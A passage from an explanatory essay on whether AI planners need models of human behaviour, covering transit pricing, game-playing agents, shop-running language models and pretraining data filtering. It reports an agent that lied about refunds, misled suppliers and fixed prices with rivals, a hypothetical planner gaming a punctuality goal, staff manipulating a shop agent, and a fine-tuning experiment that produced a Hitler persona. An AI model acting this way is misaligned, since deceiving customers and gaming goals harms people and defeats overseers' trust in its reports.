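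Riders usually respond more over several years than in the first few months, because it takes time to buy a car or change jobs. As the last row of the table shows, if the elasticity eventually doubled to −0.8, the agency would lose a fifth of its rides and gain no extra revenue.

A planner that searches for the best fare can also apply the elasticity to fares far outside the range where anyone measured it. A common formula keeps the elasticity at −0.4 whatever the fare. At $2.50 it gives about 91,500 rides, close to the simple estimate. At $200 it gives 15,800 rides and revenue of about $3.2 million a day, and revenue keeps growing as the fare rises. A planner with only this formula and an instruction to maximise revenue would keep raising the fare. The agency can impose a limit, but choosing one takes some knowledge of what people will pay.

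### When people react to the plan

Unlike the many riders an elasticity describes, who each decide separately, suppliers care about the planner's reasoning. If the agency's planner would pay up to $120 for a brake part rather than take a bus off the road, a sole supplier who works this out has good reason to ask for $119, even if the part has always cost $90. The planner can't predict that price from old invoices. Game theory can describe the bargaining formally, but the planner still has to estimate what the supplier knows and whether it would rather keep a customer than make a quick profit.

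Protests are even harder to predict from a price elasticity. In October 2019, the peak metro fare in Santiago, Chile, rose from 800 to 830 pesos, after a panel of experts applied a formula based on costs such as fuel and wages. At an elasticity of −0.4, a rise of just under 4% would be expected to reduce ridership by 1.5%. Instead, students began jumping the turnstiles, and within two weeks rioters had burned stations, the president had declared a state of emergency, and the government had suspended the increase. A popular slogan said the protest was about 30 years, not 30 pesos, referring to the inequality that had persisted since the end of the dictatorship. Fare data would not have included that grievance. The ministers knew Chile well and didn't foresee the protests either, so a planner with a human model might have done no better. But a planner without one couldn't even have considered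 whether a small rise might anger people for reasons unrelated to its size.

The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a new policy can make old measurements unreliable. Economists at the time used equations estimated from past behaviour to forecast the effects of policies that governments had never tried. Lucas objected that people's past behaviour was a response to the policies they expected then, so when a new policy changes their expectations, their behaviour changes too. For example, past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices to match, and the extra jobs disappear.

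The same thing can happen with fares. A planner can't use an elasticity measured under a single all-day fare to predict what will happen if the fare drops at 9:30, because riders have never had a reason to wait until then. Many economists concluded from Lucas's critique that a forecast for a new policy should start from what people want and what limits their choices, and work out their behaviour from that. This requires a full human model, so Lucas's argument is a stronger case than Hayek's for letting a planner understand people, at least if its job is to invent policies.

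The agency can instead try the new fare on one line for three months and measure again. This works when a trial is cheap and reversible, but it wouldn't work for the route of a new railway or a currency reform, where the country has only one chance to see how people respond.

### Psychology

A plan that gives people instructions depends on whether they follow the instructions. Suppose 40,000 people live in a flood zone and the roads out can carry 8,000 people an hour. The evacuation takes five hours if they all leave when told to, but seven and a half if 20,000 people from outside the zone also leave. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people left.

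A planner could now use that figure, but it came from one frightened population in one week and might not hold for a flood. Compliance also depends on trust, which changes with the planner's record. If a planner orders three evacuations and no flood comes, fewer people will leave the fourth time, so it can't treat the town's compliance rate as fixed.

Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that AI systems need "teaming intelligence", the ability to work well with people, and that they need it more as they become more intelligent. They acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive. One possible reason is that people can check a simple route planner's output at a glance, but may reject an odd, correct plan from a very capable system because it can't explain the plan in terms they accept. This creates a difficulty for developers, because knowledge of what people will accept is also what worried Kumar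 and Garrabrant about inspections.

Psychology matters most when a planner has to work out what an instruction means. Suppose a manager tells it to make the number 14 bus punctual. It could add ten minutes of slack to the timetable, drive past crowded stops, or cancel any bus that is running late so that it doesn't count. Each of these satisfies the instruction as written. The manager can rule them out one at a time, but she has to think of each one first, and she will lose patience before she has covered them all. Her unstated wishes are the bits in Shah's argument, and unlike a fare elasticity, they aren't a number someone can look up.

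Understanding the manager wouldn't guarantee a good bus service. Railway companies sometimes have late trains skip stops to recover time, even though the people who decide this know how it feels to watch a train go through without stopping.

### What a narrow system can still do

An AI that knows only science could still be useful, and even Shah favoured steering AI towards physics rather than marketing. In a summary posted under the transcript *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Shah added that this seemed roughly independent of technical safety work, at least for now. A company or funder can invest in materials science without first working out how to keep knowledge of people out of a planning AI.

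The commenter who compared the two teams was more dismissive and considered the ignorant AI mostly irrelevant, apart from some value in testing safety methods. The commenter also doubted that proof assistants, programs that help mathematicians check proofs, would change the world much, and wrote that no proposed solution to AI alignment is held up by an unproved mathematical conjecture. This is a fair objection to relying on a narrow system to make later systems safe. It is a much weaker objection to using one to find a better battery or a new antibiotic, which would be valuable whether or not it helped with alignment.

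Even designing an antibiotic involves people. A system that ranks molecules only by how well they kill bacteria may give the top rank to a drug that patients have to take every four hours, including at night, and many would skip doses. A doctor can prevent this by requiring that each dose last a day, so the system doesn't need to know that people sleep. This works because the doctor already knows how patients will behave and can account for it with a simple requirement that will still be valid after the drug goes on sale. No one can give the planner for the number 14 bus a similar requirement that accounts for how people will behave.

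## What happened when planners were trained without human data?

Researchers have trained planning programs without any human data, mostly to play games. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used programs that are small by today's standards. These experiments are still the clearest tests, because researchers can train a game-playing program with and without human data and compare the scores, which they can't do as cleanly with a real transit network.

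### Chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of a game and no records of human play. It learned through self-play, which means playing both sides of a game and learning from the result. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations, and this search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

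(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part brings the estimate closer to the real result. The second brings the network's first guess about a move closer to what the search found. A better network then makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 and drew 72. It also found, and often played, each of the 12 openings most common among people. Over centuries, human players had evidently learned something about the game itself that a program could rediscover without learning from them.

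Self-play works here because chess has two players and is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against every possible opponent. In an evenly balanced game, the guarantee is that the player won't lose on average. A program that has found such a strategy doesn't need to know who it is playing, because the guarantee holds even if the opponent plays badly. Two training runs may find different strategies of this kind, but it doesn't matter which one a program uses, because both carry the same guarantee.

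None of this holds when the other player is a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues show the difference with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In the competitive game, the program picks a move that should earn it 3 points against the best reply. The opponent makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, and the program picks a move that leads to 8 points if its partner responds correctly. The partner makes a mistake, and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

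### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win, which is almost impossible without help from rivals. Everyone writes orders secretly and reveals them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play, with no data from human games. They first tried it on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA outplayed top human players, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck. Its strategy was still far from the unbeatable one that exists in theory, since another program trained only to exploit its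 weaknesses won about 90% of their games.

The results were different in the seven-player game. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equally good players would average one-seventh, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from records of human games. Another program started from human games and then improved through self-play.

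| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| The program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly among programs that played somewhat like people, and those programs did even worse among copies of DORA. DORA also did badly among copies of a second version, trained by the same method from a different random starting point. Its poor results therefore came from having learned a way of cooperating that only copies from the same training run shared, not from weak play.

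In a simplified example, two allied armies can take a province only if one attacks and the other supports exactly that attack, and they can do it from the north or from the south. Both plans work equally well, but the attack fails if the allies choose different ones. If the partner chooses north with probability q, choosing north succeeds with probability q and choosing south with probability 1 − q. When q starts at 0.51, a program training with copies of itself does slightly better with north, so it chooses north more often. Its copies do the same, which raises q and makes north better still, until the program always chooses north. In another run, where q happens to start at 0.49, the program ends up always choosing south.

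Each of these results is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A convention is an equilibrium that a group happens to have settled on. If a game contains ten such choices, there are 1,024 possible sets of conventions, and two independent runs have about one chance in a thousand of agreeing on all of them. Self-play doesn't steer a program toward the set that people have settled on. More training doesn't help, because a program that always chooses north already succeeds every time it plays with a copy of itself.

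Carroll and colleagues give a real example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Programs that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. Language is the extreme case, because programs that had to invent their own would almost certainly not invent English.

### Adding a model of human play

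A year later, many of the same researchers built a program that planned with human conventions in mind. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate the moves in human games. They then had the planner maximise

expected score − λ × D(π‖τ),

where π is the planner's own distribution over moves, τ is the imitation network's, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first departs from the second. The number λ sets the price of playing unlike a person. If the other players' choices stay fixed, the best solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score.

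To illustrate λ with invented numbers, suppose that people attack from the north 90% of the time and from the south 10%, and that the southern attack is worth 0.02 more. Under the formula, a planner with λ at 0.1 would attack from the south 12% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.01 it would do so 45% of the time, and at 0.001 almost always.

When planning, the program, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as having values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. It used the lowest value for its own moves, except on the first turn. It therefore predicted that other players would behave more or less like people while it searched for the strongest response.

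Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and no one knew which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first with an average score of 27%, another ranked third with 26%, and DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The error margins were large, and the researchers caution that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. But three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

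DORA could beat top players one-on-one, but its ignorance of human play made it only an average player when it needed allies, where its 13% was close to an even share. Diplodocus fixed this by learning from human data that contained only records of moves, with no text about diplomacy, history or motives.

Ordinary self-play gradually pulled a program away from human conventions even when it had started by imitating human players. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, barely above DORA's 13%, while both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% or more. Diplodocus kept the human conventions because the penalty applied throughout training.

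### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation, unlike Diplomacy, where allies remain rivals. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and serve it, and both receive the same reward. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a simple model on the recordings to imitate a human player. They then trained one kind of agent with that model as its partner, and other kinds only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

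Sixty people then played with these agents. The agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In another, they would go round the kitchen in only one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

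Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitation player behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it may have prepared an agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not the player resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population of partners had failed in the same way.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that varied training partners could make up for much of the missing human data. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play, each from a different random start, and saved three versions of each: one untrained, one halfway to its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then trained with all 96 versions as partners. These partners had different conventions because they came from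 separate starts, and different levels of skill because they were saved at different stages. Because the partners couldn't change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soup than every alternative, including one trained with a human model, and people preferred working with it. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally often, as people do, although it was trained without human data. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent only with the finished experts, leaving out the beginners and half-trained partners, its average with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

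Varied partners can replace a human model in training, at least in a small kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had shown that a human model helps, but not that cooperation with people requires one. The comparison favoured the new method in one respect, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the human model. A better model might have closed the gap. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large collection of partners. With ten independent choices between two conventions, as in the Diplomacy example, covering every combination would take 1,024 partners.

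Their agent was also given an exact definition of success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case where the partner wanted something else. In a version of the game with both onions and tomatoes, a player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse's method still added onions to the tomato soup, and the mixed soups earned nothing. The paper proposes adding training partners with odd preferences, even ones that lower the score. But a developer then has to decide which preferences to include, and the obvious way to decide is to use knowledge about people.

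*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, 25 people scored higher with this agent than people typically do with an expert human partner, and they followed several different conventions. A single model of the average person could therefore also be the wrong training partner.

### Shops run by language models

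The newest evidence comes from language models, which, in contrast, have learned from an enormous amount of human-society data. Since 2025, researchers have put them in charge of simulated and real shops, with tools such as email and web search. These trials show what a planner gains from human-society data and what it may still lack.

In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model ran a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't work out how to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and emailed a formal notice that the business was closing. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges.

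Current models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods, reliable ones go out of business, and customers demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, compared with about $11,200 for Claude Opus 5 and $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best models work steadily through the whole year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

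Some of this success has involved dishonesty. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised customers refunds and not paid them, and had tried to get lower prices by telling suppliers that it would buy only from them. In a version with several competing machines, it had also persuaded its rivals to fix prices. The agent is told that only its bank balance counts, and it used what it knew about suppliers and customers to raise that balance. Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about this use of a human model, though here the people were simulated and the agent may have realised it.

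Knowledge of people seems to matter much less for the logistics side of the job. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines in which every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five language models did worse than fixed inventory rules that include no information about why people want snacks.

Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. After this first phase, Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop got newer models and better tools, and weekly losses became rare. Requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer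 helped more than most other changes.

The new Claudius was still easy to fool. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, and Claudius soon announced that a member of staff was the actual chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. Claudius and the AI chief executive were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* ran their own test and talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

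Claudius had almost certainly learned from many descriptions of fraud. Anthropic suspects the cause was Claudius's training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the problem was how Claudius tended to behave, and training it on more text about human nature would not have solved it. This also counts against a simple version of the case for human data, because a planner can know how confidence tricks work and still fall for one.

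Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco, with a budget of $100,000 and two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders want to find out what such an agent can't do. Luna hired its staff and chose the stock, but SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. It also didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to an SFGate headline relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many shops run by people also fail, and one shop is too small a sample to judge by.

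These experiments have no comparison group without human data. An agent that had never read human text couldn't email a supplier, so it would fail before anyone could test its judgement.

### Learning from experience

Some researchers want to bring AlphaZero's approach to general-purpose agents. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argued that learning from human data limits what AI can discover, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In one of their examples, an agent helps a user get fitter and receives rewards based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Even if such an agent learned little from books about people, it would learn a lot from these measurements of its user, which are also human-society data.

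Many of the best-known efforts also start with a model already trained on human text. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which went through ordinary pretraining and then learned to reason about mathematics and code by trial and error, without worked examples from people. Its reasoning improved but became hard to read and mixed languages. As in Diplomacy, rewarding only results had let a system drift away from the conventions people use. DeepSeek added readable examples to the next version's training.

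### From games to cities and firms

AlphaZero could play as many games as its training needed, each with fixed rules and a clear result. Its skill at one game didn't transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A firm can create similar training conditions for part of its work. Warehouse robots, for example, could practise their routes millions of times in a simulator, because boxes, unlike people, don't react to the plan.

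A city can't replay last year with a different bus network, so a planner would have to practise on simulated residents. The designers have to decide how these residents respond to a higher fare or a closed station, and those decisions form a model of human behaviour, even if the planner is never trained on text about people. Vending-Bench 2 is a small existing example, in which simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather and the day of the week. A planner trained on them could learn to set good prices for a vending machine, but it couldn't learn that people might organise a boycott unless the designers had made one possible.

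Developers could try to reduce this dependence with Strouse's method, by training a planner on thousands of invented populations with different habits and tolerances and hoping that the real city falls within that range. The kitchen agent could find out within seconds which way its partner was going and move aside, but a city's planner may have to wait years to learn how residents respond to a new railway, when it is too late to move the tunnel.

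## Can filtering keep knowledge out of a capable model, and at what cost?

The programs that learned chess and Diplomacy through self-play began with no human data, but a language model can't start that way, so its developer has to filter the corpus. Researchers have found that filtering works fairly well for parts of biology and medicine, though much of this success depends on features of those subjects that human society doesn't share.

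### Removing one part of biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had chosen as a safe stand-in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. They had a language model extract scientific terms rare in ordinary text from 15,231 of the papers, then recheck each term for relevance. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in a larger set of biology papers were in these papers. The finished blocklist had 6,178 terms.

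In a test, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents on the target subject, along with many on other subjects. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the pretraining corpus. When the researchers removed only the flagged documents that their classifier rated more likely than not to be on the target subject, they removed 0.94% of the documents. By that estimate, the strict filter, which skips the classifier and removes everything flagged, discards about eight harmless documents for every one it is meant to catch. The researchers could accept this loss because more than 90% of the corpus remained.

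They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the text left after filtering to reach that total. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt contains the question and all four options. In the completion test, it contains only the question, and software checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

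| Filter | Target subject, multiple choice | Target subject, completion | General academic exam | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist in pretraining, blocklist and classifier in midtraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

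The strict filter brought the completion score down to chance but removed only about 42% of the model's margin over chance on the multiple-choice test. Some of the remaining margin may come from guessing well among the visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar gap elsewhere in their study. They also tested whether a filtered model scored lower only because it lacked practice with exam questions. They trained it and the unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 practice documents, and both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

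The filtered models lost little on the general tests. The academic exam includes some biology, which would explain part of the 1.7 points that the strictly filtered model lost. Two of the filtered models scored more than 1.7 points higher on average than the unfiltered one, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

The filtered models' resistance to relearning the removed subject is the more impressive result. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on text about that subject, as a person who downloads an open-weight model could. This usually defeats safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. One explanation is that safeguards added later leave most of the knowledge in place and mainly change the model's behaviour, which fine-tuning easily reverses, whereas a filtered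 model has to learn the subject. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards, but the filtered models remained ignorant of the removed subject.

The researchers concede that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. It amounts to less than 0.06% of the text used in the original training, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good text to be harder than running more steps, since specialists spent over $200,000 assembling these papers and the accompanying tests.

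They also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping to make the ignorance more durable. It didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford masked individual tokens instead of dropping whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

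Labelling was the hard part, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends on the words around it, and nobody has a corpus with every word marked. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity on each token into thousands of features, many of which people can describe. They found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them at all, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. This method took too much computation to run on an entire corpus, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that takes account of the words on both sides of a token.

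The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. One of them answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria when asked ordinary health questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

The headline figure is a "compute slowdown" of over 7,000. The slowdown is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical articles. The figure is for the largest models when the researchers replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. When they removed whole documents instead, the slowdown was about 30.

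Rathi and Radford gave each model text in proportion to its size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. On medical text, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good as an unfiltered one with 21 million, and the model trained on filtered documents was about as good as an unfiltered one with 330 million. The smallest model they describe has well over 21 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely partly on extrapolation.

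The slowdown grew with model size, and a simplified formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss falls in proportion to C^−a and the filtered model's in proportion to C^−b, where C is training computation and b is smaller than a. If the two curves start from the same point, an unfiltered model needs computation C′ = C^(b/a) to match a filtered model trained with C, so the slowdown, C/C′, is C^(1−b/a). If b/a is 0.8, every hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the slowdown by 2.5. The filtered model still improves at medicine as it grows, but falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

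Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is to restore the knowledge later, which the slowdown doesn't measure. They fine-tuned their models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered one, and compared filtering with unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. At the largest size, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned one, but the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. This advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues reported, although the subject, the model sizes and the competing safeguard all differed. For every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the computation spent on training them.

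Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added even a few more errors. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious. This worked in the tests, but the models became worse at everything else and needed more computation to recover.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and, at intervals during pretraining, also adjusted the parameters to make the models worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, undoing this took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text the researchers wanted them to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

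### What developers do now

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the original margin over chance. Performance on useful tasks did not fall significantly. The nearest comparison is the strict filter's 42% on the multiple-choice biology test, though the tests and models differ.

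OpenAI released two open-weight models that month, called gpt-oss, and said it had filtered content about the same kinds of weapons out of their pretraining data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. Its researchers also fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. This was a useful check on the release, but OpenAI published no unfiltered version of the model, so outsiders can't tell how much the filter contributed to the result.

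Some developers filter much less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters released by the American company Reflection. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and left detection of particular harms to future models. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of ordinary laboratory knowledge in molecular biology, where 33% is enough to beat the median expert. Removing personal data withholds some human-society data, but only facts about particular individuals, so a model can still learn how people bargain.

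Filtering is easier for developers of biological models, because databases usually list a genetic or protein sequence under the organism it came from. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the preferred safeguard in this field. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins.

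For large language models, the computation used to run a filter is a small part of the cost of filtering. A developer can tell whether a filter worked only after training a model on the filtered data, and fixing a mistake can mean training another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

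The models in the experiments were also trained with far less computation than the ones companies release. Beam's pretraining took roughly 150 times as much as that of one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The trend that Rathi and Radford measured suggests that filtering would work better at that scale, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

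### From a speciality to a subject found everywhere

Human society would be much harder to remove than dangerous biology. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that half of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix reveal something about how people behave, and that a filter catches 98% of them, as the biology blocklist did with documents in its test. The filter would delete nearly half the corpus and still miss 59 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about three billion parameters on human behaviour alone. The same filter applied to a specialist subject that makes up 0.1% of the corpus would miss only 118 million tokens.

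A blocklist would be little use, because people use words like "promise", "owe" and "jealous" when writing about all kinds of subjects. A classifier could do better, because it can respond to meaning. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could misuse safety techniques, distinguishes keyword filters, which are suited to removing specific facts or events, from classifiers, which can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. But a classifier that correctly recognised every passage about human motives would have to delete many recipe comments, as well as most novels, news reports and court judgments.

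*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This may not hold for human society, even though it is a broad domain. The subjects researchers have tested, such as biology and medicine, have their own journals and vocabulary, and a corpus remains usable without them. Nobody has published a comparison for a subject that, like human society, runs through most of the text.

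The argument about fine-tuning is also weaker for human-society data. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that an attacker would struggle to find good text on biological weapons, but anyone who wanted to teach a filtered model about people could download a few thousand novels for free.

A developer could still try to remove narrower pieces of human-society data. Police interrogation manuals and studies of how auditors miss fraud, for example, each have a recognisable vocabulary. Rathi and Radford suggest removing writing about how researchers test and monitor AI systems. They expect their results to extend to this material but haven't tested it. For the transit planner, narrow filtering would mean withholding the inspection handbook and keeping everything else about inspectors. This is a much smaller aim than building a system without a model of humans, but the existing evidence comes closer to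 supporting it.

### Texts and tasks that reveal their makers

Even if a developer deleted every passage about people, the remaining data would still contain information about the people who produced it. Kumar and Garrabrant list these implicit human models among the difficulties with their proposal.

Suppose a developer allows only mathematics and computer code in the training data. Variable names would reveal a lot about people, so the developer replaces them with random letters and removes the comments. But the time-zone file on most computers still records that Samoa skipped 30 December 2011, when its government moved the country across the International Date Line. The JPEG format usually stores colour in less detail than brightness because people are less likely to notice the loss. MP3 discards sounds that people would not hear over louder ones. A system that worked out why these formats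 discard this information would know something about human senses without having read about them.

The tasks also reveal information about people. A developer who rewards a system for short proofs and rejects long ones reveals something about how patient the proof checkers are. If the developer then changes the task each time the system finds a loophole, the changes show what someone cares about.

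In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked them to guess each writer's location, income, sex and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A remark about a "hook turn", for instance, points to Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn at many junctions. The models could use such clues because they had learned about Melbourne from other text. The experiment shows that ordinary text contains these clues, but a model without the relevant knowledge might not be able to interpret them.

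### Inferring what was left out

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model can work out a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and Paris, which the training data identified only by a code number. Three such distances are usually enough to locate a city. After fine-tuning, the model could often name the city and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in, without being given the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

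Each distance in the Paris test was harmless by itself, and a filter for the word "Paris" would have let them all through. In another test, the model was fine-tuned only on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function, and it could then write the function as code. The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns, but they count against the claim in *Position* that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining unless post-training or the prompt supplies it.

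In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 short answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, 2025). No single answer identified him, but the model began to answer as Hitler.

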